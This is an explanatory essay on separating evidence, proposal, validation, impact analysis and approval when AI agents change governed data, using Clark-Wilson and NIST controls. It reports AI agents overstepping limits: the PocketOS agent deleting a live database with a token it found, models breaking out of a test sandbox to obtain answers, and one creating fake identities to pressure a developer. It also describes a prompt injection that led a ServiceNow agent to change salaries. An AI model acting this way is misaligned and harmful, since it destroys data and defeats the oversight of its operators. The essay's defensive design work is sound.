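# Separation of duties in agentic systems: dividing evidence, proposal, validation, impact analysis and approval when AI changes governed data

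## What separation of duties is, and what AI agents change

Separation of duties, which accountants also call segregation of duties, is the practice of dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it alone. In an accounts office, for example, the clerk who enters a payment may not release it. A second person looks at the invoice and releases the payment, and often a third compares the books with the bank statement at the end of the month. The practice also applies to any other work where one person's mistake or dishonesty could do harm before anyone else saw it.

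The University of Florida's *Separation of Duties Overview* lists the steps that should not all fall to one person: starting a transaction, approving it, recording it, reconciling it, handling the money or goods, and reviewing the reports. *Segregation of Duties*, a handbook for local governments from the Washington State Auditor's Office, describes an arrangement in which one employee takes a customer's cash, writes the deposit slip, takes the deposit to the bank and balances the statement. Nobody else is then in a position to notice if money goes missing.

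Separation of duties is meant to prevent fraud and catch honest errors. A dishonest clerk who cannot release payments needs an accomplice, and recruiting one is risky. NIST, the US standards institute, stresses fraud prevention in its catalogue of security controls, where it writes that separation of duties reduces the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists error alongside misuse and fraud in *Federal Internal Control Standards*, its rulebook for federal agencies. It also acknowledges that colluding employees can still defeat the arrangement, and that an office with too few staff to divide the work needs another control.

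Separating duties between two people does not guarantee that either will catch an error. In April 2024 Citigroup meant to send $280 to a customer's account and credited it with $81 trillion. According to Fortune (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, both a payments employee and the official assigned to check the transaction missed the mistake. A third employee caught it 90 minutes after it posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later. The third employee had noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, which is different evidence from the payment itself.

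### The parts of a governed change

A governed data store is a database, catalogue, register or ontology (a formal scheme of concepts and their relations) that others rely on and that people may change only under set rules. Examples include a land register and a bank's list of approved suppliers.

Organisations increasingly use AI agents to help keep such stores up to date. An agent is a language model that chooses steps and carries them out with tools, somewhat independently of the person who set the task. According to the trade publication TechInformed, agents usually combine a language model with external tools, data sources, memory and planning. Some also create sub-agents for parts of a job. An agent working alone can find a reason for a change, draft the change, judge it correct and apply it, much like the employee who takes the cash and also balances the statement.

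Dividing the work means giving each step to a separate component. A change then passes through them in this order:

1. An agent assembles an evidence packet, the fixed set of source passages, records and versions that support or oppose the change.
2. An agent drafts a proposal, a precise, machine-readable description of a change that nobody has yet applied.
3. A validator tests the proposal. This is a program that gives the same verdict every time for the same proposal, data and rule version.
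4. An impact report lists the records, systems and people that the proposal would affect, with counts.
5. An approver, who is a named person, accepts, edits or rejects the proposal and answers for the decision.
6. A commit service writes the change to the store. It is the only component that can, and it acts only on a valid approval.

Someone could swap one change for another between the last two steps. Approval binding prevents this by tying the approval to one exact change, usually with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the data that changes if the data changes. The organisation also sorts changes into classes, or risk tiers, that determine how much review a proposal needs. When a check cannot finish because a server is down or a source is missing, the system should fail closed, meaning it refuses the change.

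Little of this is new. The idea that only certified programs should change important data goes back at least to the Clark-Wilson model of 1987. In the following case, almost none of these controls were in place.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle records for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database in nine seconds. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's leading model. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, which appeared on X the next day.

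The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try things out, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume was stored with Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The agent searched for an API token, a string that a program presents in place of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domain names, but Railway's system accepted it for every operation, including deletion. The agent deleted the volume with a single request, which Railway's system did not ask it to confirm. The volume turned out to hold production data, the live records that customers were using.

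The backups were lost too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Both sides confirmed that Railway restored the data that Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive making contact with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, ABC News). According to Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and the company also keeps off-site backups against disasters. Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on deletions made through its programming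 interface, which its web dashboard already had.

Crane writes that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also had tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but grants that the process for creating tokens did not make that choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Both agree that the agent could reach a credential made for domain names and that this credential could destroy a database, which is what matters for separation of duties.

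Set against the list of components, the incident looks like this:

| Duty | Who performed it at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Finding a reason for the change | The agent, which met the credential mismatch |
| Proposing the change | The agent, which chose to delete a volume |
| Validating it | Nobody |
| Working out what it would affect | Nobody |
| Approving it | Nobody |
| Applying it | The agent, with the token it had found |

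The same actor held the first and last duties, and the protective steps between them did not happen. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what led to the action, because it is generated text, not a log, but this one is consistent with the rest of the record.

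PocketOS had rules for its agent, including an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing", and the incident supports that view. The agent could disregard the instruction, but it could not have deleted anything with a token that lacked permission to delete.

### What differs when the actor is an agent

The token and the missing confirmation were ordinary access-control failures. Any script with that token could have deleted the volume, and Abdelwahab points out that Railway's system honoured the request just as it would have honoured one from an automated deployment. But unlike a script, which runs the lines that somebody wrote, this agent searched for a credential that nobody had given it, for an action that nobody had requested. Once an agent can read a forgotten file, it can use permissions that would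 otherwise have sat there unused for years.

The most obvious difference is speed. Citigroup had 90 minutes to notice its mistake and some hours more to undo it. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that Crane was watching the screen when the database disappeared, but learned that something was wrong from texts on his phone. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that another coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, which is more than 400 a second. In its standards, GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls, which stop a bad event, before detective controls, which find it afterwards. That advice is much stronger with an agent, because a monthly reconciliation is no use against something that finishes before anyone can reach the keyboard, unless the damage is easy to reverse.

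Abdelwahab observes that agents take more turns than people do, and that their interpretation of a task can drift as they work. They also tend to continue after a mistake, where a person would more likely stop and ask for help. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) similarly describes an agent making one wrong decision and then taking further actions that build on it. Even an agent that behaves well can draft changes far faster than a person can read them. This puts pressure on the approver to accept changes without reviewing them properly, and tests of human reviewers suggest that many would.

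The third difference is that the text an agent reads can steer it. A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and has no fully reliable way to keep them apart. A sentence planted in a document can therefore work as a command, an attack known as prompt injection. A clerk who found the words "pay this twice and tell nobody" in an invoice would take it to a manager, but an agent might comply. This is a strong reason not to give write access to the component that reads outside documents, since it is the easiest one for an attacker to reach.

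An agent's text can also influence the person who is supposed to check its work. According to TechTarget, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an Anthropic model created fake online identities during a cybersecurity test, as part of an attempt to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. An approver who sees only what the agent writes is open to similar pressure, even when the agent is simply wrong but writes fluently.

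Personal liability helps keep a payment clerk honest, because theft can end in dismissal or prison, but an agent can't be fired or jailed. Aquino quotes Francesca Rossi, IBM's head of responsible AI, as saying that "the only accountable entity is the human being". *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, treats accountability as a separate category of risk, alongside privilege. The deterrent half of separation of duties can therefore work only through a person who has agreed to answer for the change, so the approver must be a named person.

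NIST's wording implies that two people must collude to get around the control. Two copies of one model can defeat it without colluding, because they may misread the same misleading paragraph in the same way.

Crane expected the objection that a better model would solve these problems, and answered that PocketOS had been running the best one on sale. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the incidents have continued. TechTarget's list for the summer of 2026 includes two OpenAI models that broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. It also includes three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. The developers were testing those models at the time, so the cases are weak evidence of how often an agent in an office will go wrong, but they make it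 hard to argue that greater capability removes the need for a barrier.

### A drug-dose table

The PocketOS deletion was dramatic, and somebody noticed it within minutes. Most bad changes to governed data are harder to notice. The following example and the hospital in it are invented.

A hospital keeps a drug table with 12,000 rows. Each row gives a maximum daily dose, and the hospital's prescribing software blocks any prescription that exceeds it. The manufacturer of one drug issues a revised label, the official document that sets out how to use the medicine. The new label lowers the maximum from 4,000 mg a day to 3,000 mg, but only for patients with liver disease. An AI agent assigned to keep the table current reads the label and proposes a maximum of 3,000 mg for all patients.

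The agent has the right drug, the right unit and a number that appears in the label. It has dropped only the condition about liver disease. The change involves no fraud and doesn't look like an attack, and it seems cautious because the new limit is lower than the old one. But the software would refuse prescriptions above 3,000 mg for patients with healthy livers, even when their doctors had good reason to write them, and the doctors would probably assume that the table was right.

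If the agent could write to the table, the new limit would apply from the next prescription. Asking the same agent to check its work first would help only if it read the label differently the second time. If duties are divided, the 3,000 mg figure is only a proposal, and the live limit stays at 4,000 mg. That allows time to catch the mistake, but patients with liver disease stay on the old limit until someone approves a correct version.

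## The rules that access control and change management already supply

Most of the rules for holding back a change like the 3,000 mg proposal are older than language models. They come from access control, which covers who may do what in a computer system, and change management, which covers how an organisation alters a system people already depend on.

On the access-control side, the central work is a 1987 paper by David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprinted it with the findings of a workshop it had prompted. Computer security at the time followed the US Defense Department's "Orange Book", which focused mainly on secrecy. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses usually worry more about integrity, meaning that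 no user, "even if authorized", should be able to change data in a way that loses or corrupts the company's assets or accounts.

Well-formed transactions and separation of duties both come from bookkeeping. A well-formed transaction changes data only in ways that keep the records consistent with each other. In double-entry bookkeeping, every cheque is recorded in both the cash account and accounts payable, so balancing the books reveals a missing entry. Separation of duties deals with frauds that balancing the books can't reveal. If one employee can order goods from a fictitious company, record their arrival and authorise the payment, the books will balance even though no goods arrived.

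Clark and Wilson distinguished internal consistency, meaning that the records agree with each other, from external consistency, meaning that the records agree with the world. A computer can test internal consistency, but it seldom has sensors in places such as a warehouse to test external consistency. They therefore secured external consistency indirectly, by giving each step to a different person.

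The mistaken dose limit is a failure of external consistency. A row with a maximum of 3,000 mg for all patients is as well formed as the row it would replace, so the error can be found only by comparing the row with the label.

### The Clark-Wilson model

The model uses four terms:

- A constrained data item (CDI) is data whose integrity the model protects, such as a row of the drug table.
- An unconstrained data item (UDI) is any other data, such as text that somebody has typed, or the manufacturer's label.
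- A transformation procedure (TP) is a program that takes CDIs from one valid state to another, such as a program that replaces a dose limit and logs the change.
- An integrity verification procedure (IVP) confirms that all the CDIs are valid at the moment it runs. In accounting this is the audit, which includes comparing the books with the outside world.

The data stay valid by induction. An IVP confirms that they are valid at the start, and each TP, given valid data, leaves valid data behind. If only TPs can change the data, the data are still valid after any number of TPs. This proof fails if even one write bypasses the TPs, however good the programs are. Clark and Wilson add that the TPs must run one at a time, or in a way that has the same effect, because data can be temporarily invalid during a change.

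Permission therefore attaches to programs. Many systems let a user read or write a file. Clark and Wilson let a user run a particular program on particular data, and the system records this as a triple:

(user, TP, {CDIs})

At the hospital, one triple might be (chief pharmacist, apply approved dose change, {dose rows, change log}). Another might be (drafting agent, submit proposal, {proposal queue}), and no triple would include both the agent and the dose rows. PocketOS had no such restriction, since a token meant for domain names could also delete a database.

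The model also has nine rules. People certify that the system meets the five certification rules, C1 to C5, mostly by inspecting programs and permissions by hand. The computer system applies the four enforcement rules, E1 to E4.

| Rule | Requirement | In the drug table |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Every IVP must properly confirm that all CDIs are valid when it runs | A nightly program checks all 12,000 rows |
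| C2 | Every TP must take valid data to valid data, and the security officer must list the data it may work on | Replacing a limit leaves one current limit in the row |
| C3 | The list of triples must satisfy separation of duties | Nobody's triples allow drafting and approving the same change |
| C4 | Every TP must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct the operation | The log holds the old limit, the new limit and the approver's name |
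| C5 | A TP that takes in a UDI must turn it into valid data or reject it, whatever it contains | A draft that reads "3,000" with no unit goes no further |
| E1 | Only a certified TP may change a CDI | Nobody edits rows directly with a database tool |
| E2 | A user may run a TP only where a triple allows it | The drafting agent cannot start the commit service |
| E3 | The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a TP | The agent has its own account and cannot use a pharmacist's |
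| E4 | Only someone entitled to certify a program may change the permission lists for it, and that person may not run it | The programmer who certifies the validator does not put dose changes through it |

Clark and Wilson wanted to keep the certification rules to a minimum because certification is complex, prone to error and must be repeated whenever a program changes. This is a good reason not to use a language model as a transformation procedure (TP). Certifying it would require showing that it always leaves the data valid, and showing this again after each model update. Nobody knows how to do that, so the agent belongs outside the protected programs, as a source of unconstrained data items (UDIs).

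### Treating an agent's draft as unconstrained data

In 1987 a typical unconstrained data item (UDI) was information typed at a keyboard, which might contain anything. Clark and Wilson expected a small "edit program" to handle it under rule C5. An agent's draft is also a UDI, however polished it looks.

The rule requires the program to behave correctly "for any possible value" of the input. A few hundred tests on ordinary drafts don't establish that, since a prompt injection could have shaped the next draft. The rule is also an early form of failing closed, because the program changes nothing if it can't turn the draft into valid data.

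*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a modern equivalent. In its worked example, an agent has to tidy a user's project notes by deleting drafts more than 30 days old and merging the rest. The agent can request only four operations: looking up a file's details, reading, writing and deleting. Each has conditions that must hold before and after it. A small, checked program makes the final decision on every request. It blocks two of the nine deletions, including an attempt to delete a team's design document from a shared folder as though it were a draft.

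That works because a program can look up a file's age, owner and folder. The dose error is harder to catch. An edit program that checked the drug, the unit and a plausible range would accept the 3,000 mg draft as a valid proposal, despite the wrong dose, because none of those checks covers liver disease. Better validators can catch more errors, but C5 alone can't provide external consistency, so the model also requires separation of duties.

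Clark and Wilson regarded Rule E4 as the rule that makes the scheme mandatory, but *The Clark-Wilson Model*, a set of university lecture slides by Young, lists the other eight rules and omits it. Without E4, a programmer could write a loophole into the payments program and then use it. An AI agent can create such a loophole without any dishonest intent. If a coding agent's drafts keep failing validation and it can edit the validator's rules, relaxing them may be the quickest way to finish its task.

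*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for organisations that use agents, keeps policies in a repository that agents cannot write to. A policy engineer drafts each policy, and two people in other roles sign it before it is stored there. The design's protection against collusion is explicitly conditional on intact components attesting to the data that the policy engine receives, because a sound rule applied to forged data still gives the wrong verdict.

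Sandhu and Jajodia (1990), in *Integrity Mechanisms in Database Management Systems*, called E4's central security officer "inappropriate and unworkable" because managers need flexibility over the information in their own departments. The hospital could meet that objection by letting the pharmacy appoint its own dose approvers, while still barring anyone who certifies the commit service from running it.

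Simon and Zurko (1997) found in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* that the model doesn't record who certified a program, so an administrator has to remember whom to keep away from it. A system with agents should store the certifier's identity with every version of the validator. If an agent wrote any of the code, the record should name the agent too.

### Static, dynamic, object-based and history-based separation

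Rule C3 requires separation of duties but does not define what counts as separate. Simon and Zurko collected the variants that researchers had proposed by 1997. The examples below concern a pharmacist at the hospital.

| Kind | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nobody may ever hold both roles | A pharmacist on the list of approvers can never draft a dose change |
| Simple dynamic | A person may hold both roles but may not use them at the same time | The pharmacist must leave the drafting role before taking up the approving role |
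| Object-based | A person may act only once on the same object | After drafting the 3,000 mg change, the pharmacist can do nothing else to it but may approve another drug's change |
| History-based | Nobody may perform every step of a task on the same object | The pharmacist may gather the evidence and draft the 3,000 mg change, but a colleague must approve it |

Simon and Zurko call every form of separation of duties except static separation "dynamic". They also describe operational separation, which prohibits one person's combined roles from covering every step of a task.

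Some of these rules still allow one person to draft and approve the same change. Simple dynamic separation would let the pharmacist draft a change on Monday and approve it on Tuesday. History-based separation, read literally, would let the pharmacist do both if a colleague had gathered the evidence, because the pharmacist would not have performed every step. If nobody may both propose and authorise a change, the policy has to name that pair of steps.

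It also has to define the object. If the object is the table row, a pharmacist who once drafted a change to it can never approve a later one, and a small pharmacy will eventually run out of approvers. Defining the object as the individual proposal avoids this.

#### What static roles miss

Nash and Poland (1990), in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, proposed the object-based rule after considering how purchasing departments process invoices. Formally, a clerk enters the invoice, a purchasing officer verifies the goods and the price, and a supervisor authorises payment. In practice, an officer with nothing to do helps the clerks with a backlog, and a supervisor verifies a particularly complex invoice, but the same officer never enters an invoice and then verifies it.

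Officers can safely help by entering invoices for others to verify, but they shouldn't verify invoices they entered themselves. Static roles can't enforce this distinction. If the system checks only roles, it must either bar officers from entering invoices at all or let one officer enter and verify the same invoice. It therefore also has to check who did what to each invoice.

Nash and Poland's solution is to give each object a label with a slot for every type of transaction. When someone completes a step, the system writes that person's identity in the slot, and it refuses anyone whose identity already fills another slot. If a later change to the data invalidates an earlier step, the system clears that step's slot and someone has to repeat the step. A dose proposal could carry the same kind of label, with slots for evidence, drafting, validation and approval. Any edit to the dose after validation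 would send it back to the validator.

They also warned about rules that stop people from working. If the only authorised person in the office at lunchtime has already handled an invoice, and the work can't wait, somebody will "borrow" a password. The PocketOS agent did much the same when it used a token it had found. They suggested letting a colleague repeat the earlier step and take over responsibility for it, much like crossing out one signature and adding another.

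The RGL250, a hand-held device that banks used to authenticate payment instructions, fits the Clark-Wilson model poorly. A clerk typed in the instruction without logging in, which violates the model's rule E3. Two officers, one from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team, then had to log in and confirm it. Several thousand were in use, and auditors accepted them because the officers answered for the accuracy of the clerks' work.

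This precedent is encouraging for agents because it suggests that whoever drafts a change need not be accountable if the people who check it are. But it depends on the officers actually checking. They had a short payment instruction to read, while an agent can produce many long proposals.

Nash and Poland's case against static separation rests largely on people being scarce and versatile, which matters much less for agents. A hospital can run one agent that only gathers evidence and another that only drafts, at little extra cost, and neither has to cover for the other. Static separation therefore suits agents better than it suited people, but the pharmacists still need a rule that depends on who has worked on each proposal.

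Separate accounts are not enough. Simon and Zurko point out that duties must be separate between users, and that one user may have several accounts. For agents, *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats a single agent that holds two powers that should be separate as a separation-of-duties problem, and distinct agents that can combine such powers as collusion. Its analysis of collusion covers influence as well as permissions. An agent with no right to approve changes may still be able to steer one that has that right, for example through a note that the second agent reads.

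### The controls in NIST's catalogue

Change management adds the procedure around the programs. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known by its number, SP 800-53, contains five controls that bear directly on dividing the work:

- AC-5, separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to set access permissions to match.
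- AC-3(2), dual authorisation, is the general access control for two-person approval: one authorised person's consent is not enough.
- CM-3, configuration change control, requires the organisation to decide which types of change it controls, review each proposed change, approve or reject it, document the decision, implement only what it approved, and keep records.
- CM-4, impact analyses, requires an analysis of the security and privacy effects of a change before anyone implements it.
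- CM-5(4) applies dual authorisation to implementing changes, so that a selected change cannot happen unless two qualified people approve and implement it.

Simon and Zurko trace the idea behind dual authorisation to R. Needham's 1973 observation that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open a lock that needs two keys. NIST says the two people must have the skill to judge whether the proposed change correctly implements the approved one. For the dose table, the second person to sign must therefore be able to read a drug label. NIST also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

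NIST's explanatory notes on AC-5 include two points that matter particularly for agents: staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions, and violations can span several systems. An agent that can draft a change in one application and approve it in another breaks separation of duties, even if each application's permissions look fine on their own.

An optional extension, CM-3(1), uses software to block a change until the designated approvals arrive. This should hardly be optional for an agent, because an agent can ignore a written procedure just as the PocketOS agent ignored its instructions.

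The catalogue is an incomplete guide to governed data. It leaves many decisions to the organisation, including which duties to separate under AC-5. Its CM controls cover changes to a system's hardware, software, settings and procedures, whereas a dose limit is data inside a system. The hospital would still do well to apply these controls to dose limits, because a new limit changes what the prescribing software blocks, just as a new setting would.

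### Standard, normal and emergency changes

A review board cannot meet for every spelling correction, so IT departments commonly sort changes into three types. This scheme is familiar from ITIL, a widely used framework for running IT services.

A standard change is routine, low-risk and approved in advance, provided it follows a documented procedure. At the hospital, this might mean updating a manufacturer's telephone number. A normal change, such as the liver-disease correction, gets its own assessment and approval. An emergency change can't wait for the ordinary process. If a manufacturer announced overnight that a current maximum was dangerously high, the hospital would need to act before the next prescription.

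The agent should not choose the change type, because the type determines how much scrutiny the agent's own draft receives. Its label for the change is another unconstrained data item (UDI). A program can assign the type from the fields that the proposal would alter, so that any change to a dose limit is classed as at least a normal change.

Someone who approves a class of standard changes in advance probably expects a few each week, but an agent could submit thousands in an hour. It could also split one substantial change into many small ones that each qualify for advance approval. Advance approval should therefore limit both the number of changes and their combined effect.

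An emergency can justify shortening the process, but not handing it to an agent. NIST's catalogue allows audited overrides of access controls, for example when human life is at risk, but only under conditions and for roles the organisation has defined beforehand. Its guidance on audit records also exempts immediate responses needed for public safety from dual authorisation. The hospital could let one on-call pharmacist approve an urgent reduction alone, with a colleague reviewing it in the morning. An agent could prepare the draft but should have no power to declare the emergency.

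### NIST's unfinished guidance for agents

NIST plans to adapt its catalogue to AI through overlays. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one type of system, modifies or supplements them, and sets some of the values they leave open. The project began with a concept paper in August 2025, and its proposed use cases include single agents and multi-agent systems.

Progress on the agent overlays has been slow. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, had no draft for either kind of agent system. It had only the concept paper and a January outline for predictive AI, which covers uses such as screening job applications. NIST renamed the project that day, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

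NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, which uses the project's earlier name, briefly describes multi-agent systems as agents "working in concert" with limited human supervision. The description doesn't address whether one agent may approve another's work. NIST is also publishing a blog series on agent identity, authentication and authorisation, whose second post is Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). For now, organisations that use agents have to adapt the general controls themselves.

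### What the rules assumed about people

The inherited rules assumed that programs are predictable and people are not. Donn Parker and Peter Neumann stated this contrast in their summary of the 1987 workshop, which Katzke and Ruthberg included in their report. The rules therefore certify programs and separate duties among people. An agent is software, but it is unpredictable, as people are. An organisation that treats it as an ordinary program will be tempted to certify it once and then trust it.

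Rule E3 assumes that identifying who made a request also identifies who wanted it. This usually holds for a pharmacist, who may be dishonest or mistaken but is rarely following a command hidden in a drug label. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two ways this assumption fails for agents. One is prompt injection, and the other is that an agent may treat a document as data but still make a bad judgement because an attacker wrote the text to sway it. Recognising every planted command would not solve the second problem, because the agent has to read the label to use it. Authentication prevents neither, since the request really does come from the agent's account.

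Separation of duties also assumes that a second person judges independently. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random for each operation, so that those planning to collude would be assigned together only by chance. Choosing at random among copies of one model achieves little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing groups of agents, acknowledges as a limitation of its mathematical model that the correlation between evaluators' judgements may approach 1 when they all run on the same model, and recommends measuring the actual correlation.

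The arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a certain kind of error with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*. The chance that both miss it is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.1 and the reviewers are independent, both miss one error in 100. At a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 5.5 in 100, and at a correlation of 1 they both miss 10 in 100, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

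Using different models should lower the correlation, though two models can still read the same misleading document. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), which cites Clark-Wilson as a precursor to its design, requires at least two sources to support information before it can gain authority. The sources must reach the system through separate authenticated channels or belong to separate administrative domains. For the dose change, the manufacturer's label and a notice obtained directly from the medicines regulator could qualify, but two agents' summaries of the same label would not.

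Finally, the rules relied on deterrence, which has little effect on an agent. Sandhu and Jajodia say that the ability to reconstruct events deters misconduct because wrongdoers risk being discovered. An agent's log is still worth keeping, mainly because people need it to find and repair the damage.

With those corrections, the old rules fit the components of a governed change as follows.

| Inherited rule | Where it belongs |
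|---|---|
| External consistency | Evidence packet and approver |
| C5: turn input into valid data or reject it | Validator |
| C1: confirm that existing data are valid | Validator, run regularly on the whole store |
| CM-4: analyse effects before the change | Impact report |
| CM-3: review, then approve or reject | Approver |
| AC-3(2) and CM-5(4): dual authorisation | A second approver for the higher risk tiers |
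| C2 and E1: only certified programs change data | Commit service |
| C4: append-only log | Commit service, with separate staff in charge of the log |
| C3, E2 and AC-5: separate duties and permissions | Permissions of every agent, program and person |
| E3: authenticate every user | A separate identity for each agent and each approver |
| E4: whoever certifies a program may not run it | Code and rules of the validator and commit service, which no agent can edit |
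| Object-based and history-based separation | A label on each proposal, which the commit service checks |
| Standard, normal and emergency changes | Risk tiers, which a program assigns |

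## Assigning each task to an agent, a program or a person

Knowing which duties to separate still leaves open what should perform each one. A pharmacist could check that every dose in the drug table has a unit, and so could a language model, but a ten-line program would do it better than either. Three questions, taken in order, settle most cases:

1. Can a fixed rule decide the task from recorded inputs? If so, use a validator or another ordinary program.
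2. Does the task need open-ended reading, and can something check the result before it takes effect? If so, use an agent.
3. Does the task accept a risk on other people's behalf, grant an exception or need someone answerable for the outcome? If so, use a person.

A task that fits none of these descriptions should stay with a person until somebody understands it well enough to divide it.

Programs are the first choice because they are cheap and people can test them. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon software for running groups of agents that divides the work similarly. Code computes and enforces rules, the model handles ambiguity, and the human decides what matters and whom to trust. The paper notes that, of the three, only human attention doesn't scale.

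Approval cannot be assigned to an agent because it does not meet the condition about checking. An agent can read a dose proposal and write "approved", but the commit service checks only that the approval is valid, and no later step would catch a bad judgement. Approval therefore fails the second question and moves to the third.

Most jobs need splitting before the test gives a clear result. "Update the dose limit", for example, involves reading, checking and a decision. The hospital might assign these parts as follows.

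| Task | Assigned to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a manufacturer has changed a label | Program | It can compare the new file's digest with the old one |
| Finding the passages that bear on the dose | Agent | Labels vary in wording and layout |
| Looking for evidence against the change | Agent | The search is open-ended, and others can check what it finds |
| Drafting the new row | Agent | Nothing changes until later steps accept the draft |
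| Checking the drug code, unit and row version | Validator | Each has a definite right answer |
| Checking that a quoted passage appears in the label | Validator | It can match the text exactly |
| Assigning the risk tier | Program | The tier follows from the fields that would change |
| Counting the current prescriptions above the new limit | Program | The prescriptions are on record |
| Summarising those counts in plain English | Agent | The approver can compare the summary with the counts |
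| Approving a new dose limit | Person | Patients bear the risk |
| Letting one ward exceed a limit for a month | Person | It is an exception |
| Declaring an emergency | Person | It reduces the protection that everyone else relies on |
| Writing the approved change | Commit service | It only has to carry out a decision |

The drafting agent can't set the risk tier of its own change. A second language model may suggest a tier, but fixed rules should determine the final one. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against relying on a model exposed to the same untrusted text as the request. An attacker could write that text so that the model marks a dangerous change as low-risk.

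A program can also apply a decision that a person made in advance, such as the approval of a standard change, and that person is accountable for the decision.

### Why permissions matter more than instructions

Assigning a task to an agent does not stop the agent from doing other things. In a 2025 internal security test at ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office workflows, testers used prompt injection to make an agent change employees' salaries, though the company had built it for routine HR requests. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) relays this account, which the company's chief technology officer, Pat Casey, gave to *Analytics India Magazine*.

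The agent could call a function that wrote to the compensation database. It wasn't supposed to, but nothing prevented it. The account is second-hand and gives no success rate, so it is weak evidence of how hard the agent was to persuade. But one success is enough to show that the agent's permissions were too broad. An agent with read access to leave balances and no write access to salaries might have given the testers a wrong answer, but it couldn't have raised anyone's pay.

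PocketOS's agent broke its instructions with nobody trying to mislead it, and ServiceNow's did so under deliberate pressure, but the remedy is the same.

The following permissions would suit the drug table. "Write" here means only changing the table itself, since every component has to save its own output somewhere.

| Component | Read | Draft | Validate | Approve | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
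| Evidence agent | Outside documents, drug table | No | No | No | No |
| Drafting agent | Evidence packet, drug table | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checking agent (optional) | Evidence packet, proposal | No | Comments only | No | No |
| Validator | Evidence packet, proposal, drug table | No | Yes | No | No |
| Impact program | Proposal, drug table, prescription records | No | No | No | No |
| Approver | Everything about the proposal | Edits only | No | Yes | No |
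| Commit service | Proposal, verdict, approval, drug table | No | Approval only | No | Yes |

An approver who edits the dose has in effect written a new proposal, so the validator should run again and a different approver should sign the result.

Some combinations of permissions should never occur, whatever the job title or the name of the agent:

- Drafting and approving the same proposal. Anyone who asked an agent for the draft counts as one of its authors.
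- Drafting and writing, which is the combination that cost PocketOS its database.
- Approving and writing. An approver who could edit the table directly could change a dose that no validator had seen.
- Drafting changes and editing the rules of the validator or the risk tiers.
- Using a permission and being able to grant it to oneself.
- Reading private records and sending data outside the organisation. Eisenach and colleagues give the example of a research project whose source code is private. One agent can read the code but has no network access, and it mails questions to another agent that can search the web but can't see the code.

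### Permissions when agents create other agents

A table like this is easy to enforce when the number of agents is fixed, but agents can often create helpers. If a drafting agent could create a helper with approval rights, it would effectively have those rights itself.

Eisenach and colleagues deal with this through grants, which are records of what each agent may do. A human writes the first grant. When an agent starts, the software creates a token for each power in its grant, and every operation on files, the network and other resources requires the matching token. The software doesn't offer an agent any tool that needs a token the agent lacks. An instruction planted in a document can still lead the model to attempt an operation, but the operation requires a token that the instruction can't supply.

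An agent that creates a child agent must request a grant for it. The software rejects any request that exceeds the parent's own grant, rather than narrowing the request. No agent can issue itself a grant or write to the place where its own grant is stored. At the hospital, if no agent's grant included approval, no child agent could have approval either.

L3M is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and its developers have proved that the code that runs follows several of these rules. The proofs cover individual checks, but the argument that these checks together make the system safe is informal. The proofs can't protect against a bad decision by the person at the top. If that person gives one agent both private source code and unrestricted network access, the software won't block it or warn them.

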